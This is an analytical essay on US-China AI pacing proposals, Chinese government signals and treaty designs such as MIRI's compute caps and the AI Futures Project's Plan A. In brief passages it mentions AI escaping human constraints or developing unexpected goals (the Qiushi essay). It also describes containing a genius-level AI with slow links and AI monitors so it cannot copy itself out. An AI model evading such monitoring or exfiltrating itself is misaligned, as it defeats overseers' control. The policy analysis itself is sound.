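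Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work. With a lead of about eight months over China, American companies could gain only about that much time by slowing down alone. To gain more without losing the lead, they would need China to slow down too, or would already have to be moving faster than China.

"Part 2", published on 30 November, turned the plan into principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and models would have to pass tests run by the government or licensed outsiders. The government could block internal use as well as public release.

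The most novel part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years for routine jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. The waiting period is meant to prevent the opposite extreme, in which AI builds its own successors without anyone understanding how. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has also delayed a pretraining run, the first main stage of training a new model, by six weeks.

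### How much delay the waiting period would cause

Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model, generously assuming that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. These estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

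A waiting period can delay a later milestone by more than its own length, because each new generation of AI has to wait in turn. But *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. In the paper's modelling, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei wants. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay achieves even less, because the company's other research continues. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though that may be slightly too low.

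Extra months also help only if companies use them for safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the time gained would go to safety work.

### Does pacing do too little or give too much away?

Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer. The main objection is still that safety research will take many years, far longer than the American lead, even with AI's help. The lead calculation strengthens this objection, since the United States cannot gain more time by slowing down more gently. But nobody knows how long alignment will take.

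Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite objection. Leavy thinks a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by getting everyone else to build on its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so safety rules that require recall would discourage American open-weight models. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

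The point about open-weight models is serious if most of AI's power comes from spreading it widely, but it counts against recall rules more than against a slower pace. On superintelligence, Lifland's estimates suggest that the United States would keep its lead through the waiting period. If China would otherwise automate white-collar work eight months after the United States, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months leaves the United States 3 to 4.5 months ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei similarly says America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

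## China's response and how each side judges the other's intentions

How much time the United States could gain by slowing down depends partly on what China would do. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson notes that people who argue that the United States can't slow down because China won't often begin by saying they aren't experts on China.

The claim that China won't slow down is a claim about what its leaders want. Outsiders have to infer this from what the Chinese government does and says, and they can easily mistake a newspaper column or a company's ambitions for government policy.

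### Chips, open models and a rival plan for governance

Xi Jinping warned about China's dependence on foreign technology in 2018, four years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips to China. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up its third and largest chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

China still depends on foreign companies for its best chips, as Yang Jianlei admits in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Communist Party journal 红旗文稿. Yang also concedes that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding new ones. But Yang thinks that outside pressure will push Chinese engineers towards methods that need less computing power, and that China's plentiful electricity and millions of manufacturers give it an advantage in using AI.

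Chinese companies have also competed by giving their models away. Zhou Li describes this strategy in an essay for a Beijing reading society, 周 (2026), *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone can download and which ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison. According to Zhou, leading Chinese open models cost much less to use than comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Companies adopted this strategy for commercial reasons, but state media have embraced it. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, present Kimi K3 as part of what China offers the world.

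The Chinese government's main diplomatic response came on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded there in 2026. The Chinese plan gives the United Nations a central role and promises developing countries help with computing power and training. It competes directly with the entente strategy, since both offer other countries a share of AI's benefits, but China doesn't ask them to promote democracy in return.

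On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

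The draft might be a safety measure, a way to keep good technology from the United States, or a bargaining chip like the American controls. The exemptions suggest the government doesn't want to end open releases. But the rules would give it more say over what companies send abroad, and it could apply them more strictly later.

### What the government said about pacing

Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's response to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo complained of fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. He was plainly dismissive. Many reports said that China rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but in the remarks Xinhua quoted, Guo neither accepted nor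 refused one.

The day before, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on the dangers of AI. Chen named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political system (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Chen was also worried about hostile use of AI and weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). A Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), concludes that China's leaders are more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of AI agents killing everyone.

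Such a government has its own reasons to keep AI under control, but it may not want the same controls as Amodei does. A model that never criticises the Party could still pursue aims of its own, and a government worried mostly about foreign sabotage might decide it needs better AI quickly.

State media and the scholars they quote were much blunter than Guo. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University said that big companies could afford safety tests and audits, while smaller ones would struggle to. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony. The newspaper pointed out that Amodei published his essay the day after the press disclosed Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that Anthropic was still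 buying huge amounts of computing power.

The article also quoted David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted to capture its regulators. Sacks was Trump's own adviser, and his opposition to the slowdown counts against Liang's theory. If Washington had designed pacing to hold China back, the White House would presumably have supported it.

Some Chinese scholars are more open to cooperation. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, China Daily, January 2026) proposes that cooperation start with technical safety standards, because states with very different politics could agree on them. None of these scholars speaks for the government, though state newspapers choose which of them to publish.

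### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about loss of control over AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*.

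Party officials read Qiushi to learn how to think about policy, so a warning there in Chinese is better evidence of real concern than an English speech to foreigners. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on the journal's website, repeated the warning word for word 11 days later, so its publication was unlikely to be an oversight.

But the essay is not a change of policy. Qing Yuan quotes Xi Jinping on the need to keep AI safe and controllable, while the warning about human survival is in Qing Yuan's own words. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as only the journal's view, and that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence.

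The recommendations are also much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control, with risk monitoring and emergency plans, but doesn't call for slower development. The essay asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and not to impose one model of regulation on everyone. It suggests that countries build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on loss of control, which Qing Yuan calls the more alarming danger, would come later.

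This caution makes sense given that Qing Yuan's essay blames "certain countries" for turning AI into a security issue, imposing repeated rounds of export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that trust between the great powers has fallen so far that they can hardly work together on military AI or joint risk assessment.

The essay fits with a longer record of official concern. MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects statements by Chinese leaders and diplomats in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". In February 2025 leading Chinese researchers and institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's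 Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its founding a pivotal moment. China's government evidently takes the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but it is still unknown whether the government would give up any AI progress to reduce that danger.

### Trusting an aggressor or provoking a cautious state

A government can trust an aggressive rival, or it can mistake a rival with no aggressive aims for an aggressor. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed both errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Neville Chamberlain made the first at Munich in September 1938, when he trusted Hitler's claim that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later German troops occupied Prague.

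A government can also provoke a state that mainly wanted security. In October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American forces moved deep into North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing and believed that China had no reason to feel threatened. American forces advanced, and Chinese troops attacked within weeks. Historians disagree about whether Mao wanted only security, but the advance towards his border made war with China more likely.

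In the stag hunt from the earlier worked example, provoking a cautious rival can be a worse mistake than trusting an aggressor. Trusting an aggressor lowers a country's payoff by 0.18. Racing needlessly lowers it by only 0.10 if the rival keeps holding back, but if the rival races in response, the payoff drops from 0.70 to 0.30, a loss of 0.40.

Promises are weak evidence of a state's intentions, because a state that wanted dominance would make the same promises as one that wanted only security. Political scientists look instead for costly signals, meaning acts that a state with bad intentions would be much less willing to take because it would lose more by them. Building chip factories is very expensive, but a state seeking dominance would build them just as eagerly as one seeking security, so other states can infer little about its aims from the expense.

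In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. Those divisions would have been especially useful for invading the West, so a leader planning an invasion would have wanted to keep them, while one worried about defence and the budget could spare them.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that American officials think it equally likely that China wants dominance or only security. China then calls for human control of AI, which 90% of security-seeking governments and 80% of dominance-seeking ones would do. The officials should raise their estimate that China wants only security from 50% to 53%. If China instead does something that 50% of security-seeking governments would do but only 5% of dominance-seeking ones, the estimate should rise to 91%. If China doesn't do it,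 the estimate should fall to 34%, since many security-seeking governments wouldn't do it either. An act that few dominance-seeking governments would take is therefore much stronger evidence of China's intentions than a statement that most of them would make.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies are racing to build better models. Several also want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said so for years. The main dispute is whether China's government wants to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries.

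The best evidence that China might pursue superintelligence comes from its companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A government could quickly take over such work if it decided it needed to. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception.

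China has also shown some signs of secrecy. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The draft export controls are another sign, although a government afraid of poaching or arrests abroad might take both measures without any plan for superintelligence.

Chinese policy has mostly concentrated on using AI, which is evidence against a race to superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the 红旗文稿 essay, Yang likewise describes AI as a general-purpose technology and a new tool of production, and dismisses the idea that it is a mysterious "digital life". China has also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips in order to protect its own chip industry,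 which a government racing to superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh traces the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance mainly to American sources. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were in such a race, at least in public. They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force helped spread fear of a "missile gap", but by 1961 the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles ready to fire.

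A story's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, though. American officials may have noticed something real, and a government with a secret programme would not announce it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A superintelligence programme would be harder to hide if it needed enormous data centres, but satellites can show a data centre's size without showing what its owner is training.

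Lower Chinese spending on AI doesn't settle whether China is racing either, because a country that can't buy enough chips will spend less on them whatever it wants. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Anthropic, a much younger company, has made deals worth $180 billion with just three suppliers, according to the Global Times, some of it spread over ten years. But Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

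On balance, the public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh. China is trying hard to catch up and to spread AI through its economy, but there is little sign that its government plans to use superintelligence to dominate the world. This judgement applies to late 2026, and the same Chinese companies could support a different policy two years later. It would be reckless for Washington to assume that Chinese leaders will ignore superintelligence if American companies seem close to building it.

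### The distillation dispute

American officials often cite distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as evidence of China's intentions. Distillation can cost far less than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. American companies use it too, typically to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

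Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is common, and it isn't in itself illegal. A Chinese developer might add that American companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. But opening thousands of accounts under false names is not standard practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

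It's less clear how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, China is less of a threat than it seems, because Chinese companies can't overtake American models merely by copying them.

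Distillation is therefore better evidence about trustworthiness than about a race for superintelligence. Companies that broke their suppliers' rules when they expected to get away with it might also break limits on AI development. But a company's breach of a customer agreement is weak evidence about whether its government would break a treaty. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing punished the fraud, which would suggest it would keep a treaty, or helped to hide it, which would suggest the opposite.

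### How China reads American intentions

A Chinese official has better evidence that Washington wants dominance than an American official has that Beijing does. The Trump administration put "global dominance" in its AI plan, and before Trump returned to office, Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. From a Chinese point of view, even Amodei's call for restraint is consistent with seeking dominance, because he asked China to accept limits while supporting continued chip controls and stronger measures against distillation. The Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

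Much evidence also counts against this reading. A government set on keeping China permanently behind would hardly have allowed H200 chip sales there in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Zhou lists several signs of growing state control over American AI, including talks about putting around 5% of the leading companies' shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. But Zhou also notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the American military was reportedly using generative AI to choose targets in Iran, and sees deep contradictions in Washington over who controls AI. That describes American policy more accurately than a single plan for technological hegemony does.

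In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná sees a security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Paraná also points out that talk of a race is useful in American domestic politics, since OpenAI has described AI as a race the United States "can and must win" when arguing for infrastructure and policy it wants.

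The essay is more even-handed than most state media, but it leaves out China's contribution to the misunderstanding between the two sides. China publishes much less than the United States about how its government makes decisions on AI, so American officials will tend to make bad guesses about those decisions.

### Acts that would be informative

China could send a credible signal by making a leading developer delay a model for safety reasons. If a new model failed a test for loss of control, and the government visibly delayed its release even though an American competitor had just released a better one, American officials would learn that Chinese leaders will accept slower progress for the sake of safety. A law that allowed such delays would be much weaker evidence until officials used it against an important company.

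Publishing open-weight models is some evidence against a secret sprint, because it gives rivals the results. But a developer that is behind gives up little by publishing, and it gains users. It would be much stronger evidence if a Chinese company built the best model in the world and Beijing still let anyone download it. Releasing a dangerous model would be unsafe, though, so a refusal to publish might reflect caution rather than a sprint.

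American analysts should worry if Chinese companies suddenly stopped publishing research, their best scientists disappeared into one state project, and the government reserved the largest data centres for it. It would be a weaker warning sign if China dropped its objections to Nvidia's chips and bought as many as it could, since ordinary commercial demand could explain that.

The United States could accept a binding limit on its own companies before China agreed to one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be such a limit if Congress made it law. A government that wanted dominance above all else would not give up even a few months of its lead, so Chinese officials would have reason to reconsider American intentions. They would have less reason if the United States tightened chip controls at the same time, because it would then be slowing China to protect the lead it appeared to be risking.

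Washington could also say exactly which controls it would lift, and in return for what. An offer to sell more chips if China let outsiders test its most capable models would show that the controls were about safety. If nothing China did could get them lifted, its leaders would be right to conclude that the aim was to keep China behind. But China would have to be able to meet the conditions. Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, so demanding it would look like a way of refusing to lift the controls.

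Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal cooperative intentions. Sharing would be useful, but it's a fairly weak signal, because even a country determined to win would not want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The signal would be stronger if the research also helped China build better AI, but that would make it much harder for an American government to share.

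## Proposals for mutual restraint between rivals

Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither wanted dominance, they would still have to agree on what to give up. Proposals for mutual restraint range from a slightly slower race to a permanent ban, and their consequences for the country in second place differ greatly.

### Slowdowns, caps, halts and bans

A slowdown lets AI keep improving at a lower speed. Amodei's pacing plan is one example, and Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea at their September talks. If the United States is eight months ahead and both countries halve their speed, China needs 16 months to reach today's American level. By then the United States has advanced by the same amount, so it is still ahead.

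A cap limits what a model can do or how much compute goes into training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a cap on compute. If the United States and China both set the cap at today's American level, China catches up in eight months.

A conditional halt stops progress until the parties have met certain conditions. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a halt on superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A ban, such as the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, includes no conditions for lifting it.

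### MIRI's draft agreement

The most complete draft agreement for a conditional halt is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains 15 articles and gives reasons for each. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement.

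They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft instead limits FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table gives the draft's rules and how quickly a developer could reach each limit under its assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Training compute | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit on 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
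|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 2 years | Under 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, with a few possible exceptions | – | – |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. The upper limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. Companies could keep running those models but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

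Since a big data centre could exceed the upper limit in an afternoon, the draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared and monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Factories could make new AI chips only if inspectors could track the chips.

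Better methods would gradually make a limit on compute alone ineffective. The compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 240 times as much. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. It exempts narrow applications such as drug discovery. To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields and track their jobs.

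An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run it from day to day. In an emergency, that body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Each country would punish its own offenders. A government that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI hardware. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries that never joined, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

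The enforcement system has a serious gap. The Council can order an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but if the other refused an inspection, it would have to either live with its suspicion or do something much more dangerous. The obvious fix is to bar countries from voting on inspections of their own sites.

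Scher and colleagues suggest starting small, perhaps with a promise by the two presidents not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Their governments would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. Caps would come later. The agreement has no end date, and the halt could last decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

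Part of the draft is already out of date because it assumes that existing models can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can, governments will also have to police how people use them, which would be more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models have begun to advance AI research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules for running models as well as training them.

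### Plan A

AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario combines a slowdown with a rising cap, and a deal in 2029 delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the plan opens with countries declaring their compute and pausing training, negotiating for a long time, and then resuming training under joint rules.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would get control of the chips. They would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. The essay estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips.

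Another proposal, described in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026), is to let everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code, and run any experiment that any researcher can run. If a government disliked what it saw, the two sides would talk and perhaps agree to forbid it. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

Both countries would raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the greatest human geniuses and use it to work on alignment. The plan doesn't rely on this AI being trustworthy. Developers would keep it in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor it.

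The plan discourages either side from quitting by leaving new compute exposed to destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with scenario co-creator Daniel Kokotajlo, says this could involve kill switches that the rival controls. A government that broke the deal would lose most of the computers it needed to win the next race. But the knowledge gained during the deal would survive. If the deal collapsed in 2036, both countries would restart with roughly their 2029 hardware and methods improved over seven years, so the new race could be faster than the old one.

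In *Introducing Plan A*, governments would give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons around 2040, once developers were very confident that it was aligned. People would still make policy. Superintelligence would come later, and would be delayed until 2100 if making it safe took that long. It's hard to imagine either government agreeing today to give AI the final say over a nuclear launch.

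The plan avoids a longer wait at the start because of doubts that the deal would survive. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after about two years.

MIRI's proposal would suppress the most dangerous research, while Plan A would publish it. Publication makes it much harder for a company or country to build a secret lead, and it lets outsiders spot dangerous practices. But it also gives everyone's best methods to any project that stays hidden.

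One critic objects that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, describes the stalemate over compute in detail but has no real procedure for making decisions. This is a bigger problem for Plan A than it would be for MIRI's draft, in which a deadlock leaves the limits where they are. Plan A depends on two governments repeatedly agreeing how far to raise the ceiling, and an impatient government could threaten to use its kill switches.

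A deal in 2029 might also come too late. The AI Futures Project assumed that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal, but its forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) admits that the team is still very uncertain and invites others to work out rival plans in as much detail.

### Battleships and germs

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the more encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and Japan had been competing to build battleships, at ruinous cost. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, including some still under construction. The treaty that followed stopped most battleship construction for ten years and fixed American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. It had no inspectors,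 but battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships mostly held, though governments moved some of the competition into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States and Britain partly because they promised not to fortify more bases in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers continued to resent the lower limit. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later.

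The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and its secret weapons programme continued for years.

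MIRI's proposed limits on large data centres resemble the naval treaty, because governments can find and count what they are limiting. Its research ban is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because the banned work could be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The proposal's veto over inspections also repeats one of the convention's worst mistakes.

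### Threats, pauses and the way to a deal

Simon Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of throttling to win a pacing deal that doesn't leave China permanently second. Throttling would probably mean tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and access to American models. A country that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to accept limits, but if it expects trade restrictions to leave it two years behind, it has much more reason to accept a deal that lets it draw level.

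The naval treaty supports both halves of this argument. Hughes was bargaining from strength, since the United States could afford to outbuild Japan, and Japan accepted a lower rank for only 14 years. So the United States would have to offer China a way to catch up, such as a fixed ceiling, rather than an equal slowdown that would keep it behind.

Threats can also provoke retaliation. In October 2025 China tightened its export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within about three weeks the two governments agreed to suspend many of their measures. Pressure led to a bargain, but China could apply plenty of pressure too. A threat to throttle will also weaken as Huawei's chips improve. And if throttling worked very well, an American government might prefer to keep it.

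The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favours pressure for another reason. It judges that China is unlikely to make strong commitments on AI and keep them. If that is right, even a successful threat might only get China to sign an agreement it would not keep.

Lifland would start with a unilateral pause instead, to show China that the United States is serious. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Going first would be a credible signal because the United States would have to give something up, whereas a threat looks much the same whether Washington wants safety or dominance.

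When one country has shown restraint first, its rival has sometimes followed, but not always. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and the test ban followed within two months. But when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States went on testing, and he ended the moratorium after about 18 months. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

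Kennedy's pause carried little risk because the United States had just finished a large series of tests and could resume if the Soviet Union did. An American pause on AI could have both features. If China ignored a three-month pause, an eight-month American lead would shrink to five months. The White House could announce the end date in advance, say what China would have to do for the pause to be extended, and leave its chip controls unchanged. This would be less risky than Lifland's open-ended pause and less provocative than new threats, although three months may be too short to persuade anyone in Beijing.

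### Breakout and countries outside the deal

Any deal that leaves AI chips in existence is vulnerable to breakout, in which a country quits or cheats and builds superintelligence before others can stop it. On the draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 1,000 times the legal limit in about four months. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because the chips also run useful AI.

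Their exit clause would do little to stop a superpower. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and no one is going to force the United States or China to hand over its chips. Plan A's kill switches are better because they work without the departing country's consent, provided it hasn't disabled them. But if whole economies come to depend on AI, using the switches would be ruinous for both sides. Each government might then tolerate small violations, which can lead to larger ones.

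Other countries matter less at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before anyone else caught up. That would give the two powers enough time to recruit other countries by restricting AI chip sales to members and threatening non-members with sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

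Such a system might work for a while and still cause resentment. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for everybody without anyone else's vote. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century because the treaty gives five countries privileges it denies to the rest.

### Falling compute needs

The falling cost of training is probably the hardest technical problem for both plans. *Introducing Plan A* says that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, deals that don't depend on trust become impossible. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. MIRI hopes to slow the fall in costs by restricting research, which would allow more time if it worked.

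Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to keep track of. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft cites American export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but those rules didn't stop Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, from soon being used around the world. A ban on AI research might work better, but only as long as the research needs much more computing power than writing PGP did.

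### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. People could still use existing models, and businesses would need years to make full use of them. The loss would be much greater if superintelligence could cure most diseases.

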